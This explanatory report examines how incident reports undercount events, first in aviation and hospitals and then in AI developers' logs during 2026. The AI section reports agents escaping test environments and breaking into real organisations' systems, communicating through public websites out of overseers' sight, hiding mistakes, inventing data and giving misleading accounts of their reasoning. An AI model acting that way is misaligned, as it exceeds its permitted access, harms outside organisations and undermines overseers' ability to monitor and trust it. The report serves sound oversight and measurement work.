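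The psychologist James Reason, who wrote the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, accepts most of this but rejects a complete amnesty, because a "no-blame" policy ignores people who knowingly, and often repeatedly, do dangerous things. The guide adds that employees would find it unfair. Reason wrote that aviation organisations generally judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, though this is an impression of their judgements and was not measured. A rule could therefore protect the other 90%.

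It is harder to agree on where the 10% begins. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* found that the two groups drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour differently. New Zealand's regulator wanted to act only against recklessness, but carelessness was still an offence by law. The regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

Authorities give up more by granting immunity when they would have found out about the breach anyway. In 2004 the British regulator promised not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learned about only through a report, except in cases of gross negligence. It gave up very little by doing so, because without the report it would usually have had no case. Denmark also protects a controller whose mistake a pilot has reported, as long as the controller reports it too. The authorities then give up a case they could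 have pursued, and ordinary negligence goes unpunished.

For incidents in which nobody was hurt, the Danish bargain still looks worthwhile. The law excludes accidents, so it doesn't protect a controller whose mistake causes a crash. Naviair can also retrain a controller or take him off duty if he is no longer competent. The secrecy is harder to defend, because although the regulator publishes anonymised summaries and describes what it did in response, outsiders can't read the reports to judge whether it ignored a warning. That concern is realistic, since controllers at Reagan National Airport had warned the FAA for years about the helicopter route.

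### Compulsion and automatic recording

A duty to report has little effect if the authority can't tell when someone hasn't reported. Michigan's physicians were required to report, but hardly any did. Denmark's rules work better partly because a pilot and a controller often know about the same event. Both have to report it, so one person's report can reveal that the other didn't, and anyone who doesn't report loses the immunity that comes with reporting. Where there is no second witness, an auditor could compare the reports with medical records or radar data.

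Automatic recording does not depend on people's willingness to report, and automated alerts found many of the harm events that American hospitals captured in the newer national sample. But someone still has to recognise what the system has flagged. The FAA's reviewers failed to do so with the close encounters near Reagan National.

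## What can be concluded from reports known to be incomplete?

Incomplete reports can show that something happened and how. On their own they can't show how often it happens, whether it is becoming more common, or which hospital or airline has the most of it. The reason is a simple identity:

reports = incidents × probability of reporting

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year incidents fall by 20%, to 800, but staff report 15% of them, so the hospital receives 120 reports. Reports have risen by 20% even though there were fewer incidents. Someone who sees only the report totals can't distinguish this from a year in which incidents rose by 20% and staff still reported 10% of them.

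Small changes in staff behaviour affect the number of reports most where reporting is poor. If staff start reporting two more incidents in every hundred, a hospital that was capturing 5% gets 40% more reports, while one that was capturing 90% gets about 2% more. The initial completeness also limits how much of a rise in reports better reporting can explain, because a system can't capture more than 100% of incidents. If a system that was 60% complete receives twice as many reports, incidents must have risen by at least 20%. If it was 5% complete, reports could rise twentyfold without any increase in incidents.

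Reports to England's national incident reporting system for hospitals increased too fast for the cause to be mainly a rise in incidents. According to the National Reporting and Learning System's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009), the median acute hospital trust (a trust runs one or more hospitals) reported 18.8 incidents per 1,000 admissions in 2005–06 and 48.2 two years later. In the quarter of trusts that reported least, the median rose from 1.9 to 23.8. The agency in charge credited better reporting and a stronger safety culture. Those surely explain most of the increase, but we can't tell from the reports whether incidents also rose or fell by, say, a tenth.

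### Rankings and zeros

Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. *Accuracy assessment of patient safety incident (PSI) codes and present-on-admission (POA) indicators* checked the diagnosis codes of 15 Korean hospitals against reviewers' findings. These two hospitals were the extremes:

| | Hospital J | Hospital K |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 505 | 517 |
| Adverse events that reviewers found | 23 | 82 |
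| Events with a matching code | 15 (65%) | 11 (13%) |

Anyone who counted the codes would think J the more dangerous hospital, although K had more than three times as many adverse events. Westbrook and colleagues found a similar reversal with staff incident reports, rather than codes, at their two Sydney hospitals. An audit found fewer errors at the hospital with more reports of medication incidents. Westbrook told Macquarie University that "in this instance" more reports reflected a lower risk to patients. Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, so a high count isn't proof of safety either.

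An airline that forwards its pilots' reports to NASA will look worse in NASA's files than one that leaves pilots to send their own. Sweden's national injury register misses a larger share of injuries at small companies than at large ones, so if workers at all companies were hurt equally often, the smallest companies would appear about 25% safer than the largest.

Zero reports are even harder to interpret. In the first three months of 2009, 22 of the 392 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England sent no reports to the national system. Some may have had no incidents, but staff may also have noticed none, or the organisation may not have passed the reports on. *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, by Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, found that staff at two Australian children's hospitals reported none of the 2,883 clinical errors in giving medicines that observers saw there,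 144 of which harmed a child.

If each incident has the same independent chance p of producing a report, the chance that n incidents produce none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each incident has a 10% chance of being reported, ten incidents will produce no reports 35% of the time. At 95% confidence, an absence of reports is compatible with up to 28 incidents if the chance of reporting is 10%, nearly 300 if it is 1%, and only one if it is 90%. An absence of reports is therefore reassuring only when we have other evidence that people would have reported incidents.

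### What are the reports for?

Safety specialists disagree about whether hospitals should count reports at all. Kaveh Shojania, a physician, complained in *The Frustrating Case of Incident-Reporting Systems* (2008) that reports give numerators without denominators, such as the number of patients who fell but not the number who could have fallen. He described an intern whose team had filed a batch of reports about one ward, heard nothing back and stopped reporting. The ward's count would have risen and then fallen while the risk to its patients stayed the same. Shojania wanted hospitals to use reports mainly to find rare events that expose a serious problem and that other methods would probably miss.

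Macrae, in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), argues that a report is useful mainly because it can start an investigation. In his view, hospitals copied aviation's systems for collecting reports but neglected the investigators who made those reports useful. Extra reports prompted by publicity make the trend unreliable but give investigators more to work with. He adds that a rising count can be a bad sign, because if staff keep reporting the same event, they are reporting well but the hospital isn't learning from it.

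Mass reporting is also expensive. The Health Care Blog (2009), which praised Shojania's essay, estimated that one American hospital spent $1.6 million a year of staff time on filing, reading and acting on reports, mostly without gaining useful insights. That is about 27,000 hours at the blog's assumed rate of $60 an hour. The estimate is rough, but even half that money would pay for a lot of investigation.

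Others think the count itself is informative. The agency behind the English system regarded consistently high reporting as a mark of a reliable organisation, and in 2009 it began publishing figures for each trust, partly to encourage reporting. *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency*, a study from a Japanese hospital, makes the same case within one institution: the departments with the most reports are the transparent ones and not the dangerous ones. (That hospital is among Japan's leaders in the number of reports, so this is also a flattering conclusion.)

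The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both believe that the number of reports depends heavily on people's willingness to file them. The editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls monthly counts largely uninformative except as an index of that willingness. If that's right, counts might serve as a crude measure of safety culture, but only for comparing hospitals with similar numbers of incidents, and nobody knows which those are. Counts would also stop working as a measure once hospitals got credit for filing more reports, since staff could file trivial ones, as crews on some ships with reporting quotas did. An anonymous staff survey seems a better way to measure culture.

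### Reporting rates and outcomes in English hospitals

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) tested whether hospitals that report more incidents have better outcomes, as they should if high reporting is a sign of safe care. In the first 18 months of English data, hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for risk management. But reporting rates had no apparent association with standardised mortality, which compares the deaths at a hospital with the number expected for its patients.

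One possible explanation was that reporting was still too patchy for a link to show. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, looked again once reports had passed a million a year. Their data came from 148 trusts, and they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
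|---|---|---|
| Standardised mortality | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | <0.01 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

Mortality was again unrelated to reporting. A correlation of 0.17 was enough to reach significance in these data, so the analysis would probably have detected a strong link. In the staff survey results, reporting rates had no clear relationship with whether staff had seen incidents, but they rose with encouragement and fell with punishment. But a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings, so reporting rates are also a weak guide to culture.

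The abstract states that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer negligence claims, but the tables don't support this. Neither the correlation nor the result after adjustment for other characteristics (p = 0.49) is significant. Trusts that reported more actual harm had significantly more claims, perhaps because staff are careful to document an injury when they expect a lawsuit.

Reporting may still make hospitals safer. As with the ships' near-miss reports, a high reporting rate can reflect more incidents or more careful reporting, and the two effects could cancel out. Mortality is also a poor measure of safety, because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. England's hospital regulator was already looking at reporting rates when Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use them to judge how safe a hospital is.

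The share of reports that involve severe harm is no more reliable as a measure. In 2007–08, severe harm or death made up a median of 0.51% of reports at the trusts that reported most and 1.07% at those that reported least. The high reporters probably had a lower percentage because they reported many more minor incidents. They filed three times as many reports overall, so multiplying the medians gives them roughly 0.37 reported severe incidents per 1,000 admissions, against 0.25 for the low reporters.

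### Conclusions that don't need complete reports

One accurate report is enough to show that an event is possible, and it can also reveal how the event happened. The English agency published a nurse's account of a patient with a feeding tube. A doctor had checked the X-ray and told the nurse that the tube was in the right place, so feeding began. Ninety minutes later, other doctors saw on the same X-ray that the tube was in the patient's lung. This case shows that the X-ray check can fail because somebody misreads the image, however many similar cases went unreported.

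That account came from a study of reports about nutrition in 2006 and 2007. A keyword search found 52,675 reports, and researchers at King's College London read a random sample of 4,992. They judged that 28.7% really concerned nutrition, which implies about 15,000 such reports among those the search had found. This is a sound estimate of the number of reports, but not of the number of patients who had problems with their nutrition. The finding that 23% of the relevant reports were about artificial feeding also doesn't mean that artificial feeding caused 23% of the problems, because nurses may be more likely to report a misplaced tube than a missed meal.

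Reports also give a minimum number of incidents. If a hospital has 40 accurate reports of different overdoses, it had at least 40 overdoses. Sometimes that is all a manager needs to know, for example if the hospital had assumed there were fewer than ten.

An unexpected cluster of reports is worth investigating, even though the cause may be a change in reporting. If a ward that usually reports one pump failure a month reports six, somebody should examine the pumps that week. They should also check whether one person filed all six reports, whether several describe the same failure, and whether the ward had just had training on pumps. Examining a few pumps takes little effort, so it requires much weaker evidence than announcing that pump failures have increased.

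Between January and March 2009, the English agency received about 250,000 reports, and clinicians individually reviewed the 3,698 classed as severe harm or death. The agency looked further into 134 new incidents and issued two national alerts, one about bowel-cleansing solutions and one about surgery for broken hips. It could issue these warnings without knowing how many similar incidents had gone unreported. But the lack of an alert about some other hazard would be poor evidence that the hazard was rare.

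### How to correct a count

To estimate a rate, we have to divide by the capture rate:

estimated incidents = reports ÷ capture rate

Dividing by 10% is the same as multiplying by a *correction factor* of 10. Li and colleagues also audited prescribing at the two children's hospitals, and their capture rates give these factors:

| Prescribing errors | Found at audit | Reported | Capture rate (95% interval) | Correction factor (range) |
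|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical errors | 11,302 | 36 | 0.32% (0.23%–0.44%) | 314 (227–435) |
| Potentially serious | 2,224 | 25 | 1.1% (0.76%–1.65%) | 89 (61–132) |
| Harmed a child | 40 | 4 | 10% (4.0%–23.1%) | 10 (4.3–25) |

Suppose a similar hospital receives 20 reports in a year of prescribing errors that harmed a child. With the best estimate of the capture rate, 10%, the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 errors. The range for the capture rate, 4% to 23.1%, gives totals from 20 ÷ 0.231 ≈ 87 to 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500. Allowing for chance in the 20 reports widens this slightly, to roughly 80 to 550. Most of the uncertainty comes from the audit, which found only four reported errors of this kind. Neither range includes the further uncertainty from errors that the auditors missed.

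No single factor can correct incident counts for underreporting at every severity. Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* puts the undercount of harm at up to tenfold. Multiplying by ten works for the errors that harmed a child in Li's audit (4 × 10 = 40), but for all prescribing errors it gives 360 instead of 11,302. The factor for all prescribing errors, about 314 (11,302 ÷ 36), would turn the four reports of harm into about 1,260 harmful errors.

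A single factor also hides changes in the mix of severities. If the harmful errors at these hospitals doubled from 40 to 80 and staff reported four more, the overall factor would give an estimate of 1,260 extra errors of unspecified severity. A separate factor for each severity would correctly give 40 extra harmful errors, although the estimate would be very uncertain with so few reports.

Multiplying every hospital's count by the same factor cannot correct a ranking, because the order stays the same. In the Korean study, codes captured about a third of the adverse events, so the average factor is about 3. Applying it would give hospital J 45 events and hospital K 33, but reviewers found 23 at J and 82 at K. A fair comparison requires a capture rate for each hospital, measured in the same way.

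Estimating a trend requires a capture rate for each period. Suppose reviewers at the hospital where reports rose from 100 to 120 had independently found 200 incidents each year, of which staff had reported 20 in the first year and 30 in the second. The best estimate would be that incidents fell by 20%, which is correct. But samples of that size are compatible with anything from a 53% fall to a 36% rise. To be confident that incidents had fallen at all, the reviewers would need to find more than 1,100 incidents in each year, which is more than the hospital had.

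## What did AI developers' logs and incident records miss in 2026?

AI developers log much of what their systems do during testing, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered serious incidents that had been in their logs for weeks or months. The developers usually had the evidence, but either nobody had looked at it or the people who had looked didn't treat it as an incident. Hospitals, by contrast, miss harm partly because nobody wrote it in the chart.

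Most of these incidents involved *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Each run produces a *transcript*, a log of the model's instructions, its outputs, the tools it used and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. An incident can be in a transcript without anyone knowing, until somebody reads or searches the transcript and recognises what happened. That is the *finding*. The *report* comes later, when the developer tells someone outside the company. (These stages are a shorter version of the filters between a workplace injury and the official statistics.)

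### Anthropic's four intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

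Anthropic began the search after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Nothing in Anthropic's own records had prompted it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the models' activity.

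The scan, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Until then, Anthropic had thought that the earliest incidents happened in April. In the January transcript, the model tried to abort the task but failed because of another configuration mistake, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

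Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved only seven runs, roughly one for every 69 million transcripts in the wider search. Hospitals can estimate their rate of harm from a small random sample of records because harm is common, but a random sample of a million of these transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs.

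The wider search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also claims only that it found no others of similar or worse severity, so there may have been milder incidents.

A log of network traffic could have revealed the intrusions without anyone having to read a transcript. In a follow-up letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether such logs existed for these tests and who was supposed to review them. They also asked whether anyone had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic hadn't answered when they first asked. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had extended its offline monitoring, which checks transcripts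 after the event, to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

### Why Anthropic corrected its first account

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation, and its evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

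The newer account rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and compared what they did. When Claude Mythos 5 saw stronger signs that the internet was real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it had not attacked only because it believed the internet was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

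A model's written reasoning is part of the log, but it is more like a witness statement than an instrument reading, because it can be recorded accurately and still give a false explanation of what the model did. Unlike Cruise, Anthropic reported the facts it knew, but it explained them too confidently.

Anthropic blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, but a quick report could have left the cause open. The new explanation also comes from the company itself, and Anthropic describes some of the supporting evidence as weak. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. (METR's report of 5 November, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, is separate from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points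 out.)

### Conversations that no filter checked

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that check conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where people outside the company give feedback on Claude's answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

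Anthropic still had the conversations, but not the flags that should have led its staff to the worrying ones. An employee who looked for flags from these platforms would have found none, the same result as if nobody had misused the platforms for eleven months.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided that Sonnet 5 didn't miss serious misuse.

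Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps existed. It also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February, which had rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. It now thinks the rating should have been "low".

Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks. Earlier detection could have shortened the exposure by weeks, far more than a faster response could have.

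Anthropic identified at least one incident in the Risk Report but didn't make the details public. Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft at Anthropic's request, criticised the company for removing every detail of an incident that it ranked among the most informative about how the models behave. Outsiders can't judge whether that ranking is right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its arguments but couldn't search the logs for incidents that Anthropic had missed.

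### OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, learned of its most severe known incident from the victim, Hugging Face. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have been confined to a test, attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. According to The Indian Express, the agents had already spent two months hacking through other systems without anyone realising what they were doing.

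The California Attorney General's November lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of this in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested that claim, but one possible sign is now public.

On 24 May the agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share answers to their test questions. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the posts. Someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco, apparently a person and not an agent, first browsed the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. In early September outside researchers published about 17,000 of the posts, after rebuilding the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure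 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

If the visitor was an employee checking on the agents, at least one person at OpenAI knew about the posts before the attack on Hugging Face. The posts were a good reason to search the logs, although the posts alone wouldn't have revealed what the agents were doing elsewhere.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. It said it had usually treated *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, as a subject for research papers and not as a security matter. It had seen the posts as another example of behaviour it had already described. American hospital staff similarly said they had not reported harm because they regarded it as a known complication.

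The wiki's edit history gave outsiders a log that OpenAI didn't control. According to ITPro, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to communicate, including a teacher's chemistry site. The Reuters report was based on the work of six independent investigators. Outside investigators can find only the traces that agents leave in public, so they can't see what agents did inside a private database.

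Outsiders otherwise depended on what OpenAI let them see. It allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study the agents' logs in its offices for a total of six days, and shared more than 1,000 transcripts. But it limited the investigation to some of the agents' activity during the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less detail. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, argued that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR couldn't examine, was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, much broader access, potentially including its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

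### Telling Australia about the Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. All but the last of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages. The last comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

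| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | at least 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 4 |
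| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister told the public | 5 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The first delay is easier to understand because OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs. During the second, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website that the agency didn't know about and other people could have exploited. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had done. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

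OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited nearly 36 hours. The agency then rated the incident as low impact. Even if the agency had acted within minutes of receiving the email, the portal would have gone offline only about five days sooner.

### A review that was still finding incidents

The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to look for other incidents, and by the end of July it had found more cases of agents escaping their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the six cases that the company published on 16 September, in which models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from the previous October,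 about eleven months before the public learned of it. OpenAI partly blamed missing security controls that could have caught such behaviour, which suggests that at least some of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI didn't consider any of these actions breaches. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. By 1 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters.

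OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the review had been slower than the company wanted and said it involved petabytes of logs (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). OpenAI was prioritising incidents that had seriously affected other organisations, so the incidents disclosed first will tend to be worse than those still in the logs. Milder disclosures later therefore wouldn't show that the agents' behaviour had improved.

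The company also promises to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving other organisations, can take longer, and the Medicare incident would probably have been one of these. Disclosure deadlines also can't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident.

OpenAI can find some incidents much faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it.

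### Where each gap arose

The table separates the time it took to find each problem from the time it took to make it public. The intervals are approximate, and the one for the contractors' conversations assumes that Anthropic discovered the fault in April 2026, when the classifiers started running.

| Case | Until the developer knew | From then until the public knew | Stage at which the gap arose |
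|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | up to 4 months | less than a month | Finding: nobody had searched the transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | 7 months | about a month | Finding: the first search missed the relevant transcripts |
| Contractors' conversations | up to 11 months | 4 months | Logging: the system kept the conversations but no flags |
| Agents' hacking before the Hugging Face attack | 2 months | weeks | Finding: nobody realised what the agents were doing |
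| Posts on the German wiki | apparently 4 weeks | 11 weeks | Finding, then reporting: OpenAI treated the posts as research |
| Medicare portal | up to 8 weeks | at least 6 weeks | Finding, then reporting: OpenAI was slow to tell the agency |

Better logging alone would have helped least, because in five of the six cases the transcripts or other logs already contained the evidence. In the sixth, Anthropic could still search the conversations afterwards.

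Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported AI agent incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The true median is probably longer, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

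### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

The largest reported figure comes from an Axios report with unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases include both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some come from tests that resemble red-teaming. Most had caused no known real-world harm.

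A developer can reach such a number even if its models don't misbehave often, because it may run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. At that rate, 1.3 million runs would produce about 20,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tasks to be solvable only by leaving the environment, so the 1.5% doesn't measure how often the model would try in ordinary use.

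The published counts measure very different things:

| Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Problematic behaviour by models, including failed attempts and some red-teaming | Mills, from unnamed sources |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had told about unauthorised agent activity | Slashdot, quoting Reuters |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing | California Attorney General, citing an admission by OpenAI |
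| 59 | Publicly reported incidents in Manifold's list | IT Brew |
| 4 | Intrusions into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic |

OpenAI has disputed how the lawsuit portrays it and says every major AI developer has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The share of incidents that becomes public can't be found by dividing the 59 public incidents by the tens of thousands, which would give about 0.3% if the total were 20,000. Manifold's list includes only harmful actions that the operator didn't intend, and many of the tens of thousands wouldn't qualify. Even OpenAI's own two figures don't match up, since an escaped agent can affect several organisations or none.

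## How could an AI developer measure what its incident record misses?

An AI developer can borrow most of its methods for measuring what its incident record misses from hospitals and transport. It also has better data, because its logs usually cover far more of what an agent did than a chart covers of a patient's stay. Judging by published accounts, developers already use some of these methods but not others.

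| Method | Closest equivalent elsewhere | Published use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search of transcripts | Trigger tool | Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts |
| Checking monitor flags against staff reports | Capture rate | OpenAI |
| Estimating the total from the overlap | Capture-recapture | None known |
| Planting test incidents | Releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch | OpenAI and Anthropic |
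| Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts | Review of randomly chosen admissions | None known |
| Comparing the agent's log with an outside record | Comparing pilots' accounts with flight recorders | Unclear, though researchers have tested it |

All of these methods need a fixed definition of an incident. "The agent reached a computer outside its test environment" will give more consistent counts than "the agent misbehaved". METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

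### Searching in two stages

Anthropic's largest scan worked much like a trigger tool, with signs of internet access as the triggers. It found only seven runs with serious intrusions, about one for every 1.3 million flags, whereas about 30% of triggers in the Swedish orthopaedic study pointed to an adverse event. No hospital could handle Anthropic's rate of false alarms, but a developer can if an AI model does the reading.

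Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend this trade-off for rare events, such as a coding agent deleting a database. People can easily check a few hits by hand, so the priority should be to avoid missing any events.

The choice of signs still limits what a search can find, so each kind of incident needs its own signs. For example, an agent may invent the data in a report without using the internet, and a first stage that looks for web addresses would miss that incident.

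### Staff reports and monitor flags

For everyday work, developers rely on offline monitoring, in which *monitors*, usually AI models, flag suspicious transcripts and people examine some of the flags. Employees who use the agents also report bad behaviour, so the developer has two lists to compare.

Suppose that in one month staff report 20 incidents and monitors flag 60 that people confirm as real, with 12 on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the 20 that staff reported (60%), and staff reported 12 of the 60 that the monitors found (20%). The Lincoln-Petersen formula then gives the total:

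20 × 60 ÷ 12 = 100 incidents

The two lists contain 68 different incidents, which leaves about 32 on neither. Because the lists are short, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 69 to 126.

The true number will be higher if staff and monitors tend to miss the same kind of incident. For example, if there were another 50 incidents in which everybody accepted the agent's excuse, the total would be 150 and the monitors would have found 40% of it, but the two lists would be the same.

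The developer should also leave false alarms out of the calculation. If the monitors had flagged 300 transcripts, and only 60 of them showed real incidents, someone who used all 300 would estimate 500 incidents instead of 100.

OpenAI made part of this comparison in its March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, reporting that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The overlap in the formula would then equal the whole staff list, so the estimated total would equal the monitor's own count, with no incidents missing. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this result shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The number of staff reports also matters. A monitor that flagged all of 30 staff reports could still be missing about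 10% of the kind of incident that staff report, since a monitor with that miss rate would flag all 30 about 4% of the time.

The bottleneck is confirming which flagged transcripts contain real incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from the companies' own reporting that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding runs go forward for review. AI agents often review the flags first, so a monitor can flag an incident that no person ever sees.

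The developer could estimate how many incidents it misses at this stage by having people read a random sample of flags as well as the most alarming ones. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen flags were real incidents, a week's 100,000 flags would contain about 5,000 incidents, with a range of roughly 1,600 to 11,000.

### Planted incidents

A developer can also test its monitors on incidents it has made up. It writes transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, mixes them with ordinary ones and counts how many the monitor flags. The share it flags is the monitor's *recall*:

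recall = planted incidents flagged ÷ all planted incidents

A monitor that finds 40 of 50 has a recall of about 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%.

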